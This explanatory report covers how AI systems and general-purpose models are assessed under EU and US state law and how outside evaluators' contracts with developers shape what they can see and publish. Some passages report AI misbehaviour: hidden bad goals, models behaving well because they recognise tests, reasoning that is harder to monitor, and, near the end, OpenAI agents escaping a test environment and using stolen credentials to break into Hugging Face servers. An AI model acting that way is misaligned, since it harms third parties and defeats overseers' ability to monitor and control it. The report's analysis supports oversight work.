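A notified body has more limited access to the model than some voluntary evaluators. It starts with documents, whereas the UK AI Security Institute usually starts by running the model. A notified body can demand the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means and makes a reasoned request. Presumably it can still run the finished software, since it needs to do so to carry out its own tests. The restriction protects trade secrets, and it may do little harm for face matching, because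 ordinary tests reveal the error rate. It would be a bigger problem for a system that can detect when it is being tested.

After the launch, the company must let the notified body into the premises where it develops the software. The notified body carries out periodic audits and may run further tests. The company must also report any planned change that could affect compliance. If the company wants to install a new face-matching model, the notified body decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or to require a new assessment. But systems that keep learning in use do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented for the first assessment.

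### The certificate, the declaration and the CE marking

By the time the stadium software goes on sale, it has a certificate, a declaration of conformity and a CE marking. Of the three, only the certificate is an outsider's judgment.

| | Who makes it | Which high-risk systems need it | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The notified body | Those that go through Annex VII | The notified body has found that the system meets the requirements |
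| Declaration of conformity | The provider | All | The provider states that the system meets the requirements |
| CE marking | The provider | All | The provider displays that claim to buyers and authorities |

The provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 47*. The declaration must state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility", give the signatory's name and function, and identify any notified body and certificate. *Annex V*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, also requires a statement that a system handling personal data complies with EU data protection law, an important requirement for a company that scans the faces of 30,000 people.

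The Act defines the CE marking, also found on toys and phone chargers, as a marking by which the provider indicates conformity, although it looks like an official seal of approval. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters, and under the European Commission's text of *Article 48* the number must also appear in any advertising that mentions the CE marking. A recruitment tool that the provider assessed alone carries the letters without a number. An employer who knows this rule can tell whether a notified body was responsible for the assessment, though probably not many employers know it.

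The company remains responsible for the stadium software after the notified body issues the certificate. If the software breaks the requirements, it was still the company that declared it met them. Whether people harmed by the software could also claim against the notified body, which normally has to carry liability insurance, is a separate matter. The company also decides whether to release the software. It might decide against release because 30 false alarms a game would be bad for business, even though the notified body had accepted them.

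A certificate for an Annex III use lasts at most four years, and one for AI in a regulated product at most five. The provider can have it extended after a reassessment. *Article 44*, as published by the European Commission, requires a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider corrects it by a deadline. The body's decisions must be open to appeal. *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires notified bodies to tell the authority that oversees them which certificates they have issued, refused, suspended or withdrawn.

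Four years is a long time in AI, where GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and both Astra models came out within a single year. Audits and the duty to report changes should help with systems that develop quickly. They will help less if the software stays the same and somebody invents a new way to fool it, such as a printed mask. The company would have to notice the new method through its own monitoring, or the notified body would have to find it in an audit.

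### Who may act as a notified body

Each member state has a notifying authority that designates and supervises notified bodies. It may designate only organisations that meet the conditions in Article 31, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*. The European Commission's text of *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of any other business with an economic interest in the system. The organisation, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could conflict with their independence. They may use a system they have assessed if the organisation needs it for its operations.

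A notified body also needs enough permanent staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI. Those staff have a duty of professional secrecy towards everyone except the notifying authority, so they can't be expected to publish findings as detailed as those of METR and the UK institute. The public may learn that the stadium software has a certificate but never learn about the 30 false alarms.

A notified body with long experience of product testing may know little about attacking AI models, and might want to hire a specialist such as Irregular. The Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 33* allows this on three conditions. The subcontractor must meet the requirements of Article 31, which could rule out a firm that also advises developers. The notified body must take full responsibility for the subcontractor's work, and the provider must agree to the arrangement. The Lyon company could use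 that veto to keep its secrets from a firm that also works for a rival, or to exclude the most thorough tester. If the notified body then found the evidence insufficient, it could still do the tests itself or refuse the certificate.

If a notified body ceases its activities, its certificates can remain valid for nine months, provided that another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems and fully assesses them within that time, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* explains. If a notified body no longer meets the conditions and its member state does not act, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation under *Article 37*. These powers concern the notified body, so anyone who wants action against a particular system already on sale has to go to a market surveillance authority.

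### Later dates, missing standards and new designations

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the starting date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Without standards or common specifications, every biometrics company would have needed a notified body while the system for designating notified bodies was itself behind schedule.

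The new dates also exempt more systems from assessment. A system already on the market on the starting date needs no assessment unless its design changes significantly. It counts as on the market once the provider has sold the first unit of that type and model. If the Lyon company had sold one copy to one stadium in November 2027, it could have kept selling the same design to other stadiums for years without a certificate. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

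Work on the standards began well before the postponement. The first draft to reach public consultation, on 30 October 2025, was prEN 18286, which covers quality management systems. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains that providers who follow it will get the presumption of conformity only after it is adopted and cited in the Official Journal. Even then, following it would not be enough for the Lyon company to assess itself, because the standard covers how a company organises its work, and the exemption for biometrics depends on standards for the system. The German technical association VDE has described another draft, prEN 18285, which is meant to help notified bodies by setting out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement.

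The Commission has to publish a list of notified bodies and keep it up to date, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 35 Identification Numbers and Lists of Notified Bodies*. For a provider, the number of bodies on the list matters less than whether any of them may assess its kind of system. The 2026 regulation added codes that show which kinds of system each body may assess. A notified body for the stadium software would need the code for remote biometric identification, and presumably also the one for AI that processes images and video. Other codes cover generative AI and "emerging" technologies, including AI agents.

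The regulation also tries to speed up designation. An organisation that wants to assess both medical devices and the AI in them can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law provides for that. An organisation designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and the result counts for all of them, as the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. This should produce more notified bodies sooner. Whether they will know enough about AI depends on how closely the notifying authorities examine that part of the application.

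### AI inside regulated products

The regulation also rewrote Article 43(3), on AI in regulated products. If a program that looks for tumours in X-rays counts as a medical device, for example, its provider follows the conformity assessment procedure in the medical device law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. The old text gave the notified body access to data and, as a last resort, to the model. The new text also requires an assessment of the provider's quality management system, followed by audits.

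Organisations that already assess medical devices may also assess compliance with the AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act, as long as an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. The regulation's preamble describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the AI requirements begin to apply to medical devices. The article gives the January date only as a deadline for applying. An organisation whose application is still pending in August 2028 may therefore be unsure whether it can continue these assessments.

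Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The new Article 43(3) confirms that they keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, provided that they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. Manufacturers had worried about this because AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment, which seems to imply that every such product must go to a notified body. If a product falls under both a product law and Annex III, the provider follows the product law.

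Other changes reduce the number of products that need an AI assessment. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery has moved to a separate part of the Act, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

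### When the AI Office is responsible for the assessment

For a small number of systems, the 2026 regulation gives a public authority a much larger role. The new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for certain third-party assessments before the systems go on the market.

The rule covers systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. It also covers systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as designated by the Commission under the EU's Digital Services Act. In both cases it applies only to high-risk systems that already need a third-party assessment. For systems built on a company's own model, the regulation excludes regulated products, which leaves only biometrics. If OpenAI used one of its models to build a service that reads shoppers' emotions from a shop's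 cameras, and did not apply harmonised standards, the AI Office would be responsible for the assessment. The Office would have had no such role in the launch of Astra.

OpenAI would apply to the Commission instead of choosing a notified body itself. The Commission would entrust the tests and assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf, and could withdraw the work immediately if the notified body did it badly. OpenAI would still directly pay the notified body assessing it.

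The AI Office becomes responsible not only for ordering the evidence but also for the assessment, which must verify that the system complies with the Act and "may be placed on the market". Legal responsibility for deciding whether a system conforms therefore seems to pass to a public authority. In practice the notified body will examine the system, and the AI Office may nearly always accept its findings. The new rule does not specify whether the AI Office could overrule a notified body that wanted to approve a system, or which of them would sign the certificate.

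Under Article 47, OpenAI would still have to sign the declaration of conformity and assume responsibility for compliance. It would also still judge, in its own risk-management process, whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and decide whether to launch. The AI Office could stop a system that did not meet the requirements, but OpenAI would remain responsible for determining that the system was safe.

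The AI Office also supervises these systems once they are on the market. It can inspect the provider's premises in the EU, order access to the system and impose fines. If the emotion-reading service went wrong, the AI Office could be in an awkward position, because it would be investigating a system that a notified body had approved on the Commission's behalf. If it found that the service should never have gone on sale, it would also be faulting its own assessment.

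## General-purpose models, where the law asks for outside evaluation but no certificate

OpenAI did not need a certificate or a declaration of conformity to release GPT-6 Astra in the EU. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require companies that provide the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are large-scale dangers, for example to public health or security, that come from the models' advanced abilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a company can do this. Its safety and security chapter normally requires outside testing before release, but the company decides whether the risk is acceptable.

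The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

### What the developer decides

A signatory first writes a framework for managing systemic risks. For each risk, it normally sets tiers defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The signatory must also justify why using these tiers will keep the risk acceptable. Four risks always need tiers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

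Before release, the signatory compares the model with its tiers and adds a safety margin, which must allow for tests that missed something, safeguards that attackers get around, and abilities that improve after the assessment. The signatory may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, then assess the risks again. This process separates the safety determination from the release decision more clearly than OpenAI did with Astra.

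The AI Office receives the company's reasoning but does not approve it. The company must give the Office its framework within five business days of adopting it, and a Model Report by the time it releases the model. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. People could be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees all the evidence.

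### When outsiders have to test the model

In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. There are two exemptions.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have been through the full assessment, with its report in the AI Office's hands. The signatory must also know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

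- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- It has no other known difference that could materially increase the risk.

The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. Astra was very unlikely to qualify on cyberattacks because it did far better than its predecessor on Irregular's tests. A smaller and cheaper version of Astra might qualify.

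Under the current criteria, a model that skipped outside testing through this exemption could apparently serve as the reference for the next model. Several minor gains could then add up to a large one that no outsider had tested. The Code requires a wide safety margin where the comparison is uncertain, and reasonable grounds for concern would rule out the exemption. But the company judges both points itself unless the AI Office challenges it.

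The other exemption is for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it still finds nobody, it can release the model without outside tests, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable because few organisations can do the work, and a shortage of testers would otherwise hold up releases. A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. A company that wanted to avoid outside testing could read these criteria strictly and claim that nobody qualifies.

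Evaluators must also have adequate access, information and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, but Apollo Research had only three days with Astra. Apollo could presumably reuse tests it had already built, and the other evaluators may have had longer.

Outside testing continues after release. Unless the similarity exemption applies, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

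### What the Model Report must contain

In the Model Report, the company must explain how it decided to go ahead, and whether and how outside evaluators influenced that decision. It must also explain why it chose those evaluators and attach any of their reports that confidentiality agreements allow it to share. It must describe the access and resources they had, or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the company must show that it met the conditions for an exemption.

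For Astra, such a report would cover how OpenAI assessed Irregular's weaker evidence on hacking and Apollo's doubts about its own results. OpenAI would not have to agree with either evaluator. A company can meet this requirement by reporting that it read an evaluator's warning, gave it little weight and released the model anyway, though it would still have to justify accepting the risk.

That justification must be detailed and include the conditions under which it would no longer hold. The company must also supply its risk estimates, all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office should therefore be able to tell whether the company considered a risk small, or considerable but tolerable. The public may not be able to tell, because the company has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary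 to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### How the AI Office can get its own evidence

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, a power that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the foundation of the enforcement system. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may do so if the documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

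The Commission can appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to do the evaluation. It can require access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, and can ask for source code. CMS reported that the draft detailed rules also covered model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

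These experts are in a stronger position than evaluators a company invites, because the Commission chooses them and the company risks a fine if it refuses access. But if they found a jailbreak that reliably defeated Astra's protections against hacking, they would report it, and the Commission would decide whether the danger justified action. Under Recital 164 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission could require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

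The Office may struggle to use these powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office began on 24 August by sending providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

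### California and New York

Neither of the main American state laws on advanced models requires outside testing. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A very capable model trained with less computing power would not count. The law concerns "catastrophic risks", broadly the risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

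The developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess these risks and its safeguards. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require an audit or give third parties a say in the release. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by disclosing that fact.

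New York's RAISE Act has almost the same disclosure rules as California's law. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the use of third parties, which is slightly more demanding than California's wording. They must also file a statement with a new state office before they develop or operate a covered model in New York, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not safety, and the office does not approve models. The office can make rules and may add reporting requirements, so it could ask for more detail about outside tests, but it is doubtful that it could use that power to require an audit.

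| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders test the model? | Yes, with two exemptions | No | No |
| What must the developer disclose about them? | Who they were, their access, their available reports and their influence on the decision | How it approaches using them, and how far they were involved with each new model | As in California, but "in detail" |
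| Who sees this? | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public | The public |
| Can the outsider block a release? | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

Legislators in California and New York considered audits and dropped them. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, a draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act also included a third-party audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

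Without audits, a state attorney general may struggle to find out that a developer has broken the law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement may therefore reach only fairly egregious cases. Insiders might reveal some violations in California, where SB 53 protects safety staff who report them. New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final version of its law.

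Both states can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. This gives published promises some legal force, but also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to three outside evaluations and completes two has broken the law, though it probably would not have if it had committed only to outside evaluation "where appropriate".

### OpenAI's answer to both sets of rules

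OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similarly cautious wording. It serves as both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, the company said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Under its new framework, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts, who may include independent evaluators. That wording is enough for California, but the Code requires outside tests unless an exemption applies. OpenAI had five organisations test Astra. If it released its next model without any outside testing, it would not break this part of its framework, so California would have no case against it on that ground, but the EU might.

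The framework has three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, though the Code requires them. OpenAI describes its work on that risk as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. This may be true of influence operations, which are easier to spot once under way, but the Code makes no exception on that basis. The full version of the framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

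The highest cyber tier closely matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Since the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, OpenAI would have had to add a fourth tier before it released Astra. The Code and SB 53 both allow such changes if the company explains them. A fourth tier would be useful if it marked a point at which OpenAI would hold a model back. But a developer that adds a tier whenever a model reaches the highest one can keep releasing models indefinitely.

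Under the framework, a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework does not name the person or committee that decides whether to release it. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees important changes to the framework. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there. OpenAI attributed the decision on Astra to its "leadership".

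The Code expects companies to divide responsibility for risk clearly. It recommends that a board committee oversee risk management and that the executives who run research or products be responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who runs neither, monitors them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) concentrates on this part of the Code because it most needs clarification. An evaluator who thinks OpenAI misread a test result needs to know whom to persuade, although the EU can fine OpenAI Ireland without knowing which executive approved a model.

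### Whether a developer can set limits it will never reach

These rules are supposed to make developers answerable for their judgments about safety. One objection is that a developer that sets its own limits can satisfy them with almost any evidence.

Suppose a developer sets its lowest biological risk tier at the point where a model can help an expert design a new pathogen. Its latest model can't do that, but it can talk a beginner through making a known one. The developer tests the model carefully, outside evaluators confirm the results, and the announcement that the model is within the company's limits is true.

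In California this might well be legal. The developer has published its framework and followed it, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the thresholds. The attorney general could sue if the company made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a claim that this model was harmless could qualify. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the developer could point to its careful tests. The penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

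The Code makes the same trick much harder. Its description of biological risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, so the developer would have trouble justifying tiers that ignore beginners. The AI Office would see the justification and the test results, and it could appoint its own experts and order changes. In the EU, a developer must answer for the quality of its judgment, whereas California and New York mainly require it to keep its promises and tell the truth. But this difference depends on the AI Office examining the tiers closely and being willing to reject them.

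Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, makes the subtler objection that the Code requires companies to justify their criteria but lets them decide how much justification is enough, and that many other value judgments look like technical details. In some of Astra's tests, for example, OpenAI counted a refusal to help as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That choice makes a model look more dangerous, so few people would complain about it, but a less cautious company could make the opposite choice with as little notice. In Martino Lena's other example from Astra, which is more worrying, OpenAI found that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. More testing could show how much harder monitoring had become, but not whether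 releasing the model was worth that loss.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such choices. Each company would record what it chose at each point and why, and the Office could compare companies and question the outliers. This would make it harder to hide a value judgment in a methods section, without requiring regulators to fix safety limits for a technology that changes every few months. A company could still fill in every entry and release a dangerous model. The Office would have to reject its reasons as inadequate, and until the Office has rejected some company's reasons, developers can only guess how good theirs need to be.

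## What evaluators agree to when they test a company's models

The AI Office will find it easier to reject a developer's reasons if outside evaluators have seen enough to challenge them and are free to do so. Developers and evaluators mostly use contracts to settle what the evaluators can see and say. The terms depend partly on the job, and developers have given outsiders four main jobs.

| The evaluator's job | What it is asked to conclude | Example |
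|---|---|---|
| Run its own tests | What the model can do, or tends to do | OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 |
| Review the developer's methods | Whether the developer's own tests are good enough | OpenAI's gpt-oss models, 2025 |
| Review the developer's written conclusion about risk | Whether the evidence and reasoning support it | METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, 2025 |
| Assess from inside, as an embedded assessor | Whether the developer's claims about training, safeguards and internal use are true | OpenAI's pilots, late 2026 |

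No evaluator in these cases appears to have had the power to delay a release.

### What GPT-5's testers signed

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, several outside organisations tested it with their own methods. METR estimated the model's time horizon, SecureBio ran its virology test, and Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations of what the model could do and tended to do.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers had early versions of the model and some of OpenAI's own results. Those working on hacking and biology had versions with and without safeguards. Several testers could also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can reveal that a model is doing badly on purpose.

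In return, the testers signed non-disclosure agreements and let OpenAI review and approve what they published. The same document includes excerpts from such contracts. Under one set, evaluators may publish research based on their results if the use is non-commercial, they reveal no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own results, the outputs of any non-public model version, and the terms of the contract.

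Suppose a security firm tests a model with its safeguards off two weeks before launch and finds that the model can break into a common hospital records system. The firm reports this to OpenAI, but under these terms it cannot tell anyone else without OpenAI's permission. The restriction remains after launch because the version without safeguards never becomes public. If OpenAI refused permission, the firm could not even say that a contract prevented it from speaking, because the contract's terms are also confidential.

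A second set of excerpts, which uses the term "Researcher" instead of "Supplier" for the evaluator, is less restrictive. Researchers can publish noncommercial work based on the public version of a model. Most information, but not trade secrets, stops being confidential after two years. Researchers may also disclose what a law or court requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That exception does not cover a voluntary warning to a regulator, so an evaluator would apparently need OpenAI's permission to give one, unless another clause or a whistleblower law protected the evaluator.

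OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both checks are reasonable, because testers of unreleased models learn commercial secrets, and publishing instructions for breaking into hospitals would be dangerous. With GPT-5, METR and OpenAI informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and the informal understanding would have been little help to METR in a dispute.

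The excerpts deal with secrecy and publication and do not mention release dates. OpenAI also offers to pay its assessors. Some decline, and OpenAI says payment never depends on the results.

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of individual experts a version of the model that refuses no request and asked them to try biological scenarios of their own. The experts scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI then used these opinions in its own assessment and drew the conclusion itself.

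### Checking the method instead of the model

In August 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot take such a model back after release, so judging its safety beforehand matters more than usual. The main question was whether someone with bad intentions could retrain the models to reach "High" capability in biology or hacking. High is the threshold below Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

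OpenAI investigated by trying to do the retraining itself. Few organisations outside the large developers have the computers and staff to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review it. Over several weeks it gave them records of the tests and details of the retraining, and they sent back recommendations. OpenAI says it changed the final procedure in response. It published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

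Such a reviewer can improve the evidence before the decision, while a tester who finishes in launch week can only add to it. The published list also lets readers judge whether OpenAI had good reasons for rejecting recommendations. But the reviewers had to trust that OpenAI ran the experiment as described, and OpenAI chose which recommendations to follow. Even if OpenAI followed most of a reviewer's recommendations, that did not mean the reviewer agreed that the models were safe to release.

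The usual terms on confidentiality and approval apply to this work as well, since OpenAI describes them as covering all its outside assessors.

### What METR made of Anthropic's conclusion

In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review a conclusion about risk in Anthropic's pilot report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

The formal review began on 20 August, when Anthropic sent a small team at METR an unredacted draft. Anthropic also gave METR an internal team's critical review of the draft, samples of data from its tests of the models' alignment, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. The two sides talked in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic allowed METR to ask Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

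METR needed some information that no test would have revealed, so it sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. It had done the same with OpenAI for GPT-5. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to bring out roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen. Anthropic's answers remain confidential.

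A company could give false answers, or the person filling in the form could be wrong. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and to let METR interview employees who had not read them to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but the method is promising because a company that wanted to mislead METR would have to expect someone on its staff to notice.

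METR's follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not check everything this way. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

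METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low. It accepted the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks. It mostly accepted two others, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It had three significant objections:

- Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing them down, so that people reading its reasoning would see nothing wrong.
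- Anthropic was too confident that the model had not behaved well simply because it recognised the tests.
- For some kinds of sabotage, such as tampering with safety research or with the training data of later models, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the task.

METR did not think these objections changed the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable. That reason will not apply to much stronger models, so the same objections could change the conclusion of a later review.

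An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. Readers see a milder review than METR first wrote because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime, addressing many of the original complaints.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked and reasonable, and persuaded Anthropic to summarise some information it had planned to withhold. Such a review is useful because readers of a redacted report otherwise have only the company's word that the missing parts are unimportant.

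METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, but made no changes. As with GPT-5, METR's informal understanding was that the company would check for leaks and not try to approve conclusions. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were already on sale, so even a damning review from METR could not have delayed their release. It might have affected later models, since Anthropic intended its argument to apply to similar models.

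### A report the companies could not veto

In early 2026 METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give up the right of approval. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March and assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response. The pilot agreements gave no company the right to approve the public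 text.

METR's report was about how companies use AI, so METR did not tie it to any model's release. An outside assessment of this kind can take place months before the public gets a model, or cover a model that is never released. If the evaluators find something alarming, the company decides whether to change how its own staff use the model.

To get this far, METR agreed to let any company leave, without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its information. A reader therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and left. The option to leave also gave the four remaining companies some bargaining power, because METR would have lost a quarter of what it was studying if one of them had left.

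The companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. It did not tell readers about the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting such claims is ordinary editing, but the lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because a regulator or customer would want to know which company's controls are worst. METR wrote that it stood by its conclusions but had not designed the pilot to provide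 robust accountability.

The companies' concession did not extend to tests of individual models. METR again worked under a non-disclosure agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams both had to approve its post. Lawyers may need to check for trade secrets, but giving a communications team the same power is harder to justify, because its job includes protecting the company's reputation.

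### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the usual outside testing could not have caught this incident. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and the incident arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that only employees use. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators cannot examine those procedures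 if they have access only to the model. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

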